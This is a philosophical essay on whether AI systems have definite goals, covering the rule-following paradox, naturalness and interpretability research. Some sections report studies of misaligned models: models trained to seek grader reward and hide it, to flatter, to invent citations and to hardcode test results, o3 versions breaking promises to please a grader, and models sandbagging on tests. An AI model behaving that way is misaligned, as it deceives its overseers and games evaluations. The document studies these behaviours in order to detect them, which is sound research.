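In his 2006 paper, Schwarz goes further and suggests that the theory could do without objective naturalness. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. We could say she wanted soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Schwarz thinks ordinary assumptions about people rule this out, since such a desire is even stranger than a desire for a saucer of mud. A saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of soup, so naturalness can't explain why the desire for mud is strange. He also doubts that we defer to fundamental physics when we use everyday psychology to say what people want.

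Weatherson keeps naturalness but divides it into two kinds. Metaphysical naturalness concerns real resemblance and the laws of physics, while epistemic naturalness concerns which generalisations we can reasonably make from experience. Colours, for example, are not especially important in physics, but we reasonably infer the colour of the next emerald from the colours of earlier ones. Weatherson argues that Lewis's theory of thought needs only the epistemic kind, and that everybody has to accept that kind. Without it, the emeralds we have seen would give us as much reason to expect the next one to be purple as green.

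These disagreements affect whether the principle applies to machines. If naturalness is a matter of physics, it is the same for people, Martians and robots, but currents may be more natural than doors. If it depends on what we find reasonable, doors will be more natural, but the interpreter is then assuming that the machine generalises as we do. That assumption may be true, but it needs evidence.

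Schwarz also objects to the objective version as an account of words. Suppose people introduce the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If a word always meant the most natural candidate, "poiu" might mean only the members of the administration, without anybody knowing. Schwarz argues that a word can't have a secret meaning if a community uses it to communicate something else. Goals are different, because a system can have a goal that nobody has noticed, including the people who built it.

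### Simple in which language?

Engineers can't avoid these questions by measuring simplicity as program length, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A computer can store "deliver" in a shorter program than "queliver", but that doesn't show that delivering is mathematically simpler. The same problem arose when an interpreter tried to infer rewards from behaviour.

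Suppose a programming language has no command for delivering but has the commands "queliver" and "bleliver". "Bleliver" puts a parcel in the canal if it weighs less than 20 kilograms and takes it to the door otherwise. In this language, a program for quelivering is one word long. A program for delivering is longer because it needs a disjunction: "queliver the parcel if it weighs less than 20 kilograms, and bleliver it otherwise".

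Most programmers would find this language perverse, but they can't show this by counting words, because someone who starts with "queliver" would get the opposite result. Lewis avoids this problem by saying that the ordinary language is objectively better because its basic terms are more natural. He still has to decide which logical words count as basic. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud discusses whether words such as "or" can be more or less natural, as predicates can. If they can't, it is unclear why an extra "or" should count against quadding.

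A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity limits how much the choice of programming language can matter. Measurements in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. For very long outputs, this difference is relatively small. But if the interpreter takes 1,000 bits and two goals differ by only 20, the choice of language can easily reverse which goal counts as simpler.

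When engineers ask what a neural network has learned, however, they only need to know which functions that kind of network learns easily from that kind of training, not which language is the one true language. Experiments can help to find the answer, which could favour delivering, quelivering or something nobody has thought of.

### Do networks learn the concepts people use?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed an optimistic answer in 2021, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of an object make no difference to anything far away. To predict how a parcel will affect a van's suspension, you need its weight but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth conjectures that short summaries such as weight capture nearly everything that matters at a distance, that many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries, and that these are mostly the concepts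 people already use. If he is right, a robot that learns about its surroundings will probably form something like our concepts of a parcel and a door.

This resembles Lewis's view, but it is a claim about the world and about learning, so it could turn out to be false. Researchers can test part of it by comparing separately trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they checked whether its nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement, and they left open whether that was a lot or a little.

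Networks that process the same kind of data can agree much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text in both forms. The translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means two lists point in exactly the same direction. This would be very hard to achieve if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. But people wrote most of what such models learn from, so the agreement may come from human language and not from the structure of the world.

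Some of the reported convergence also comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even if the networks have no more in common. After they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, the similarity in how networks arrange items overall largely disappeared, but the similarity in which items they place close together remained. The networks therefore do seem to share something, but less than a common representation of the world.

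Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they use human concepts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, but a network put them in a different category. It might classify a dog as a cat, for example. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these photographs alone. The labels looked random to people, but the new network sorted unaltered photographs into ten categories with about 63% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

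The new network must have learned from patterns in the pictures that people don't notice but that do help to tell cats from dogs. Different networks often pick up the same patterns, which is why a picture altered to fool one network frequently fools another. So networks can converge on features that people don't use. A robot that recognised doors in this way might detect doors in the same places as every other robot, and still take a parcel to a patch of wall that no person would mistake for a door.

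Training does not always find the most natural function that fits the data. Addition is the obvious function to learn from sums, but the models that Barman and colleagues trained mostly failed on numbers slightly longer than those in training. This result counts against inferring from the naturalness of addition that a model trained on sums will add. It does not undermine Lewis's principle, because he never claimed that learners would find natural functions.

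Even where networks learn human concepts, there may be several natural goals that an agent could have. The CoinRun agent could have been aiming for the coin or the end of the level, and neither goal is grue-like. A robot that has learned what a door is might use the concept to deliver parcels, avoid collisions or predict where people will come out, so finding the concept in its network doesn't show that doors are part of its goal.

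## Does looking inside a system settle what it wants?

Besides looking for concepts in the robot's network, engineers can trace how each part affects the next, all the way to the turning of the wheels. Perhaps the robot's goal is a fact about this machinery that behaviour alone can't reveal.

### A machine that adds

Kripke considered a similar answer to the sceptic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those he rejected. The answer is that you are a machine whose workings embody addition. This seems to stop the regress of interpretations, because a machine's instructions simply make it move.

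Kripke asked what "the machine" refers to. If it is a program written on paper, the sceptic can reinterpret its symbols, just as he reinterpreted "count". If it is a physical object, it can handle only finitely many sums, and it can break down. Suppose a wire melts and the machine answers 5 to 68 + 57. A designer who built it to add will call this a malfunction. But a designer who wanted quaddition might have chosen that wire because it would melt at the right moment, and would say the machine is working perfectly. The physical facts explain why the wire melted, but they don't determine whether the melting is a fault. Kripke concluded that what counts as a malfunction depends on the designer's intentions, which are what the sceptic was asking about.

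Designers' intentions are an even worse standard for trained networks. The people who trained the CoinRun agent meant it to get the coin. If their intentions decided what counts as a malfunction, we would have to say that the agent wanted the coin and malfunctioned whenever it ran past the coin.

Some philosophers look to a system's history instead and say that a part malfunctions when it fails to do what evolution or training selected it for. This account doesn't require a designer, but it doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agent is malfunctioning, because getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in training.

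A better reply appeals to causal structure. Philosophers have worried that even a wall performs every computation, because we can label its changing states however we like. The usual answer is that a system performs a computation only if its states cause one another in the way the computation requires, and would also do so for inputs it never receives. The wall fails this test because its states would not have changed in the right way if the input had been different.

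This also helps with the melted wire. Suppose a calculator adds column by column and uses the same small circuit for each column. To quadd, it would need another part that responds when a number reaches 57 and switches the answer to 5. A wire would count as such a part if it melted only for those numbers, but not if it melted on hot days. If engineers find nothing that responds to 57, the sceptic has to say that the calculator is a quadding machine missing its most important part. Similarly, a robot in which nothing responds to weight has no mechanism for quelivering.

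Causal structure still doesn't determine some of the labels. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if "high" stands for true, but "or" if "high" stands for false. Likewise, if the robot scores every route and takes the one with the highest score, the score may measure how much it wants the outcome, or how much it dislikes the outcome if its planner picks what it dislikes most. We can't determine which from a circuit diagram without some principle about what makes a state a desire.

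### From computations to goals

Chalmers proposes a research programme that would need such principles. He calls it propositional interpretability because it aims to identify a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a parcel is at the door or wanting it to be there. Davidson's interpreter started from behaviour and Lewis's from the physical facts about Karl. Chalmers starts from computational facts about the system and relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history. Nobody could collect all the physical facts about Karl, but engineers have nearly all the computational facts about their own systems.

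Ideally, looking inside a system would produce a "thought log", a running record of the system's attitudes. At one moment a chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. But the log could be restricted to active or important attitudes. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not.

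Chalmers finds two main principles in philosophical theories of what inner states represent. One is *information*, according to which a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. If a unit in a network is usually active when the picture contains a cat, it probably represents cats. The other is *use*, according to which a state represents whatever it directs the system's further processing and behaviour towards. For desires, this means roughly that a system wants whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true.

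The use principle rules out the reversed reading of the robot's score, because a state that makes the robot pursue an outcome doesn't count as dislike. But it doesn't rule out Lewis's perverse robot, which wants parcels in the canal, because that robot also acts in ways that would achieve its goal if its beliefs about vandals were true. The information principle may help. Suppose the robot has an inner state that is active when it leaves a parcel at a door, and that in training those parcels nearly always reached the householder. The state then carries information about householders getting parcels, not about vandals. If this fixes what the robot believes, we can work out from its behaviour that it wants to deliver.

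Chalmers doubts that either principle gives a complete theory. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract matters such as addition or democracy, and the use principle leaves a lot undetermined. Even together, they may not distinguish between things that always occurred together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level.

Current methods also work better for beliefs than for goals. In causal tracing, researchers garble the words "Eiffel Tower" in a model's input, then restore the model's original activity piece by piece until it again outputs that the tower is in Paris. They can then alter the layer that mattered most, so that the model outputs Rome instead and generates advice to fly there to see the tower. But the altered model doesn't output "Eiffel Tower" when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome, so the edit doesn't simply replace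 one belief with another.

A second method uses a probe, a small program trained to read a fact off a network's activity. Researchers trained probes on a network that played the board game Othello, and could tell from its activity whether there was a black piece on a given square. When they changed that activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a board with a white piece on that square. Training these probes took many positions in which the researchers already knew where the pieces were, and training a probe for goals would take many cases in which they already knew what the system wanted. Chalmers doesn't see an obvious way round this.

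Researchers can use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into millions of simpler features, without deciding in advance what to look for. In one model they revealed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge constantly. But sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and a feature that is active when a model flatters someone may mark the behaviour without being a goal of flattering. Models that reason in writing sometimes state their goals, but Chalmers warns that these statements are often inaccurate and leave out important attitudes.

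### How language models add

Kripke's own example, addition, is easier to study because researchers know which function to look for. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined how three models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

The researchers found that each model represents a number as a position on each of four dials and a line. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively, and the position on the line corresponds to the number's size. To add 7 to 8, the model in effect turns the 10-number dial forward seven steps, from 8 to 5, the last digit of 15, and turns the other dials forward seven steps too.

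To test this, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum and replaced its activity for the first number with its activity for a different one. This raised the model's score for the answer to the new sum by up to 8.34. When they inserted only what the dials and line predicted, the score rose by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial formula. The dials and line therefore carry most of what the model uses to add.

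Nothing in this description changes at 57, which counts against Kripke's version of quaddition but doesn't clearly favour addition. All four dials return to their starting positions after 100 numbers, so they can't distinguish 125 from 25. A model with only the dials would match addition for sums below 100 and go wrong after that, much like quaddition with a different threshold. The missing hundred has to come from the line or something else. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out exactly how the model combines the dials for two numbers into the dials for their sum, and understanding that step would help most in working out which function it computes.

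Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion after studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found no single method of adding or subtracting, only a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B favours answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to features such as whether the first number is even. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these fitted a recognisable heuristic. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

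On this account, addition has no special status in the mechanism. The bag could include a rule for numbers of 57 or more, and the model computes whatever function the rules jointly produce. This might also explain why the models that Barman and colleagues trained failed on numbers slightly longer than those in training, since rules for particular ranges don't cover numbers outside them. But nobody has shown that those models add in this way.

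The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a dial that goes round every two numbers records whether a number is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the method they describe may be one of several that a model uses at once. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) still calls the mechanisms of arithmetic "debated" and proposes that models carry digits by rounding a continuous quantity. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions whether models rely on the circuits found so far. It cites a study in which probes detected information about carrying, but that study did not show that the model uses this information.

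Looking inside a model can rule out a particular rival to addition, such as a function that changes at 57, if researchers find that nothing in the model responds to that number. To show that the model is adding, they would also need to agree on which of its many regularities make up the mechanism.

### Searching for hidden objectives

Researchers can check their findings about a model's goal against a known answer only if somebody has put the goal there on purpose. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores from the systems that rate models' answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the model's objective then investigated it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. In a later exercise, investigators had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access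 to the models' behaviour alone was not enough.

Contests between human teams are hard to repeat, because people can't search again for an objective they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. Some targets learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, by one of two methods.

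The investigator could talk to a target and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour, and the investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of target and tool. With conversation alone, 35.5% of attempts succeeded. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

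Tools that examined a target's inner activity did less well. On the easiest group of targets, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the more effective training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. One problem was that the investigator failed to interpret the evidence correctly. A sparse autoencoder showed that one target represented the input and output formats of programming contests. The target's hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed it.

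This evidence comes from current tools and a fairly small investigator, and it doesn't rule out better clues in a network's activity. In one group of targets that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. With a tool that described the target's activity in ordinary language, it found the behaviour in 14 of 16, although two of the tools that used only the target's outputs did slightly better.

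Audits like these can reveal a rival hypothesis that nobody had thought to test. They are less useful for choosing between goals that produce the same behaviour, because researchers know how they trained the model but not what it wants as a result. A model trained to flatter may want people to feel good, want their approval, or have a habit of flattery that serves no further goal. In all three cases, the audit counts as a success if the investigator reports that the model flatters people.

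### Changing what a model believes

Suppose we want to know whether the robot wants to deliver parcels or to annoy householders, and it believes that only a parcel at the door annoys them. We could change that belief so that it thinks people love finding parcels at their doors and hate fetching them from the depot. The robot will then keep delivering to the door if it wants to deliver parcels, but will start leaving them at the depot if it wants to annoy people.

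Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did something similar with versions of OpenAI's model o3. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which an automated grader scored the model's attempts and training favoured high-scoring behaviour. A model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do what its developers want will behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what the grader and the developers each preferred. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences.

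In one experiment, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then couldn't complete its task without it. One version of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership insists on completing tasks at all costs. The table shows how often we should expect a model with each goal to break its promise, and how often the two versions did.

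| Goal or model | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest | Rarely | Rarely |
| To complete tasks | Often | Often |
| To do what leadership wants | Rarely | Often |
| To do what the grader rewards | Often | Rarely |
| o3, early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| o3, late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior fits only the goal of pleasing the grader. Before it saw any of the documents, it broke its promise close to 87% of the time, which would also fit a simple goal of completing tasks, but changing its beliefs ruled that goal out. The early version shows a much weaker tendency in the same direction. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the late version also depended more on the grader's supposed wishes than the early version did.

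The researchers ran a larger experiment on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, with four versions of o3 and 36 retrained copies of each. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. Their choices among the other three changed comparatively little. If later versions were just better at absorbing documents, those choices should have shifted too.

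All of this comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which is plausible, but the test is less convincing if a wrong result can be put down to the model rather than the method.

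The method also depends on knowing which belief has changed. In early trials, the researchers taught models about only one party's preference at a time, so they couldn't tell which party a model was trying to please. For example, a model trained to please leadership read that European law favored a certain style, concluded that leadership did too, and adopted it. The researchers gave the parties opposite preferences to prevent this inference.

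A determined sceptic can still say that the late version of o3 wants to please leadership, and that documents about leadership's love of honesty somehow convinced it of the opposite. This fits both the 87% and the 9%. As with Lewis's perverse robot, the sceptic can choose how the model responds to evidence, and the documents are just more evidence. The model's written reasoning counts against this reading, though such reasoning can be inaccurate. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an example, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, considered how its answer would be graded, and broke the promise.

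Better evidence would come from finding the state that represents leadership's wishes, by seeing what activates it in ordinary cases, and then checking that the documents changed it as intended. Researchers have begun similar work on how models represent graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently depending on how easy it is to cheat on them. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered the reward it earned in training. This suggests that the model uses information about grading to earn reward. It may do so because it wants reward for its own sake, or because high scores protect some other goal from further training.

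## What if there is no fact about which goal a system has?

When two goals could each explain why a model seeks reward, we naturally assume that it really has one or the other, even if nobody finds out which. Some philosophers gave up the similar assumption about people, and argued that we could keep talking about meanings and desires much as before.

### Agreement within a community

In the solution he developed on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke concedes that no fact about Jones makes it true that he means addition by "+". Kripke then considers when we are entitled to say that Jones means addition, and what we gain by saying it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we may say it if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially for simple sums, and if his mistakes are ordinary ones like forgetting to carry, not bizarre ones like answering 5 to 68 + 57. Saying this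 about people is useful because it identifies those we can deal with. If I want to buy five apples, I need a grocer who goes on counting as I do.

Engineers could treat the delivery robot in the same way. They would say it aims to deliver parcels as long as it does roughly what they would do with that aim, and fails only in ways they can understand, such as skidding on ice. By saying this, they let other people know that they can hand the robot a parcel. If it then took a heavy parcel to the canal, the engineers would stop saying it has that aim.

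This is a fair description of how people often talk about machines, but it helps little with unfamiliar ones. Jones can agree with us because we add too. If a system pursued something that no person has ever pursued, there would be no community it could agree with, and safety researchers especially want to know about such goals. The robot that delivers only when it can see the inspector's orange van would also pass the community's test if people watched it only when the van was there.

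### Two scales for one temperature

Davidson accepted that several interpretations of a person can be equally good, but denied that this makes beliefs and meanings any less real. Similarly, water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius, but both scales describe the same real temperature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Quine had inferred from the same indeterminacy that there is no fact about what speakers mean. Davidson instead identified meaning with the structure that all the best interpretations share.

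Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, discusses one of Davidson's examples. A speaker accepts the sentence "A is green" when her interpreter expected her to call A blue. The interpreter can say that she has made a mistake, or that her word "green" also covers some bluish shades. If everything else about her fits both interpretations, Davidson thinks there is nothing more to know. She can't settle the matter by saying "By 'green' I mean green", because the interpreter can understand that sentence either way too. Similarly, a language model's statement about what it wants wouldn't help us choose between interpretations that differed over both its goals and what its words mean.

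Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig object that equally good interpretations can contradict each other. Suppose one theory implies that "Alpha is a gavagai" is true if and only if Alpha is a rabbit, and another implies that it is true if and only if Alpha is a squirrel. If both theories are right, then Alpha is a rabbit if and only if it is a squirrel, which is false. Davidson had answered a similar objection by saying that the theories describe different languages, and that we can assign a speaker's utterance to either language if we adjust the rest of our interpretation accordingly.

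He could say the same about the robot. We can say that it wants parcels at doors if we also attribute to it ordinary beliefs about what happens to parcels, or that it wants parcels in the canal if we also attribute to it a belief in vandals. Asserting both goals without specifying the beliefs that go with each would be like saying that the air is at 0 degrees and at 32 degrees without naming the scales.

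This seems consistent, but nobody has any reason to care which scale a thermometer uses, and people may well care whether a robot is hoping for vandals. Davidson has to say there is no real difference here, because he holds that the evidence available to an interpreter covers all the facts about meaning. Gross suggests that psycholinguistics and neuroscience may supply further evidence, which neither the interpreter nor the speaker could get by ordinary observation. For an AI system, records of the network's activity are evidence of this kind. Davidson's comparison is therefore most plausible for rival interpretations that still fit equally well after engineers have examined the network's activity.

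### The intentional stance

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed; for example, we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, across many situations, really has beliefs and desires.

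This may seem to make desires depend on the observer's ignorance. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating how each particle will move, without mentioning what anyone wants. Dennett replied that they would miss something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, yet fail to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagined a man who rings his wife to say that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. A human eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. This would look like magic to a Martian who had to calculate what would happen at every junction.

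*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) made the idea more precise. Data contain a pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item. For example, suppose a picture made of 900 black and white dots shows alternating black and white bars with a few stray dots. "Ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is shorter than a list of all 900. Similarly, "it takes parcels to the addresses on them, except for these eleven" is much shorter than a list of the movements in the robot's log. Using the trivial reward function, which gives 1 to whatever the robot does, doesn't shorten the description, because the function has to include the whole log.

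Dennett thought that Davidson's comparison with temperature made indeterminacy look too harmless. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a brief and mostly accurate account of what Ella believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Brown's account need not be the better one, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong. Each treats his own wrong predictions as noise, and Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

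Suppose that Brown and Jones predict what the robot will do on 1,000 trips. Brown thinks it wants to get parcels to doors, and Jones thinks it wants to finish its round quickly. They are both right about 930 trips and both wrong about 10. They disagree about the other 60, and each is right about 30 of those, so each predicts 960 trips correctly. If neither can find a way to improve his account, then on Dennett's view there may be no fact about which goal the robot has, even though the two goals lead to different predictions.

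Dennett expected such cases to become rarer as systems became more complex. A thermostat's states are barely about heat, because we could connect the same device to a water tank and it would regulate the water level instead. If we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel at the best price, it would be hard to think of anywhere else it would work, and so hard to interpret its states as being about anything else. He concluded that radically different interpretations of human beings are "practically negligible".

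This gives some reason to expect less indeterminacy in more capable AI systems, but it doesn't rule out the interpretations that Lewis constructed by swapping worlds the subject can't tell apart. Dennett can exclude those only by relying on his rule that we attribute the beliefs and desires a system ought to have. For people, he starts from a familiar list of desires, including survival, comfort and food, but there is no such list for a trained network.

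### Goals as basic facts

Other philosophers think that Kripke's sceptic should never have been allowed to ask for a fact of some other kind. Kripke had called it desperate to say that meaning addition is a basic state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies:

- Boghossian says that Kripke needed to show that there is something wrong with irreducible facts about meaning, and never did. His own view is that facts about the content of thoughts are irreducible.
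- John McDowell rejects the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before anything can accord or conflict with it. Without that assumption, the regress of interpretations never starts.
- Barry Stroud thinks that the sceptic wants facts that could explain meaning to somebody who didn't yet understand anything. No facts could do that, so failing to find them should not worry us.

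These replies are attractive when applied to people, because people are surer that they mean something by their words than they are of any theory of meaning. Nobody is that sure that a robot has a goal. If a robot's goal were a basic fact that depended on nothing else, two robots could have identical circuits and movements but different goals, and no investigation could reveal the difference.

Some non-reductionists claim only that meaning can't be explained in other terms. What someone means could still depend on physical facts. On this view, a robot's circuits might determine its goal even though no formula would let us derive the goal from them. Engineers would then have to judge each case much as people judge each other, with no guarantee that their judgement is reliable for machines.

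### Does the denial undermine itself?

If nobody means anything, then the sentence "nobody means anything" doesn't mean anything either. Similarly, someone who says there are no beliefs presumably believes it. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, replies that this objection begs the question, because a philosopher who rejects all talk of beliefs won't describe her own state of mind as a belief. She needs another way to describe it, and her view is implausible until she provides one, but it isn't incoherent. Devitt himself thinks the evidence so far strongly favours the existence of beliefs.

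Boghossian gave a subtler argument in 1990 against philosophers who still talk about meaning but say that such talk doesn't state facts. Wright (1993) sets it out in *Eliminative Materialism*. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are none about truth, and "true" doesn't stand for a real property. But these philosophers also say that sentences about meaning, unlike sentences about snow, are not candidates for truth. That distinction requires "true" to stand for a real property after all.

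Wright thinks they can avoid contradiction by calling sentences that describe facts "true" and other acceptable sentences merely "correct". They must then admit that their own division of sentences into these two groups is only "correct", which is strange but not contradictory.

Kripke's solution faces a similar difficulty. It lets us say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours, but there must then be a fact about what this condition requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia argues, the sceptic denies facts of this kind.

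None of this affects someone who denies only that AI systems have definite goals. Her own words have meanings, so she can state her view, and it can be true in the ordinary sense. But she may find it hard to confine her denial to AI because, as Boghossian pointed out, the sceptical arguments apply to anything that has content. If her reason for denying that the robot has a definite goal is that it might be trying to queliver, or that we can exchange the worlds it can't tell apart, she must say the same of Karl and herself.

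She therefore needs a reason that applies to machines and not to people. She might say that people have basic intentions and that nothing suggests robots do. Or she might appeal to Davidson's view that only creatures with a language have beliefs and desires, although that would not clearly exclude a chatbot. Wright adds that the meanings of words depend on what speakers believe and intend, so if she denies that a chatbot has any definite beliefs or intentions, she will have to say that its sentences get whatever meaning they have from people.

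### The case against measuring AI goals

Rajcic and Søgaard give separate arguments against identifying goals from a system's behaviour and from its internal workings. They question what counts as wanting cheese, and they also object that behavioural measures usually assume a single agent. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and each can see where the other goes. If one heads away from the cheese, the other must judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell in order to choose its own best move. The computation needed to model such situations grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

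This shows that goals can be hard to measure, but a question can have a definite answer even if nobody can compute it. There is a fact about whether White can force a win at chess, however long it would take to work out. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that lacking a measurement of something is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

One argument against looking inside a system for its goal is that different mechanisms can produce the same goal. Another is that a goal may depend partly on the system's surroundings. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese even though it is aware only of searching for something yellow. These points make it harder to build a general goal detector, but they don't show that there is nothing to detect. Dennett's stockbroker could order his shares in countless ways, but it is still a fact that he ordered them. If goals depend on surroundings, engineers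 need to study the surroundings too.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained other programs to identify each network's task from its weights. Those programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in weights. But anyone who ran the networks on fresh examples from both tasks could probably tell which task each had learned. If so, the weights did determine what each network had learned, and the programs failed to extract it.

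Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model researchers use to describe it. Dennett would accept much of this but add that the fit is objective. The practical disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Rajcic and Søgaard say that, as long as researchers make their assumptions clear, they are open to the opposing view that such measures are useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory.

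*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the older arguments about indeterminacy to Chalmers's proposal for a running log of a system's beliefs and goals. If a system's attitudes are whichever ones make the best sense of it, and several sets do this equally well, there may be no unique log to recover. The log's contents would depend on choices the interpreter had already made. The paper concludes that we must either reject this view of attitudes or justify stricter limits on interpretation.

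A follower of Davidson could reply that temperature records also depend on a choice of scale and are still informative. This is a good reply if people use the log to predict what the system will do. It is less satisfying if they want to know whether to trust the system, because one acceptable log might describe a robot that cares about householders, and another a robot that hopes their parcels end up in the canal.

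### What would indeterminacy cost?

Suppose there is no fact about whether the robot wants parcels in houses or in the canal. If the two interpretations agree about everything it would do, householders get their parcels either way, and a safety inspector doesn't need to choose between them. If they disagree about some situation the robot could meet, there is a fact about what it would do there, and that fact supports one of them. So it may seem that indeterminacy can never matter for safety.

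The case of Brown and Jones shows that the second half of this argument is too quick. They disagree about 60 trips, and even a complete record of those trips doesn't settle which goal the robot has. Engineers attributed a goal in order to predict what the robot would do in situations nobody had observed. There is still a fact about what it will do on each of the 60 trips, but neither goal reliably predicts it. If a mistake on one of those trips would be dangerous, engineers have to test that situation or study the mechanism in detail.

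The first half holds only if "everything it would do" includes what the robot would do after engineers altered it, for example by retraining it, editing its memory or copying parts of it into another machine. If one interpretation implies that deleting a certain state would stop the deliveries and the other implies it wouldn't, the engineers can test this by deleting the state in a copy. If the interpretations agree even about changes like these, it is hard to see how choosing the wrong one could make anybody less safe.

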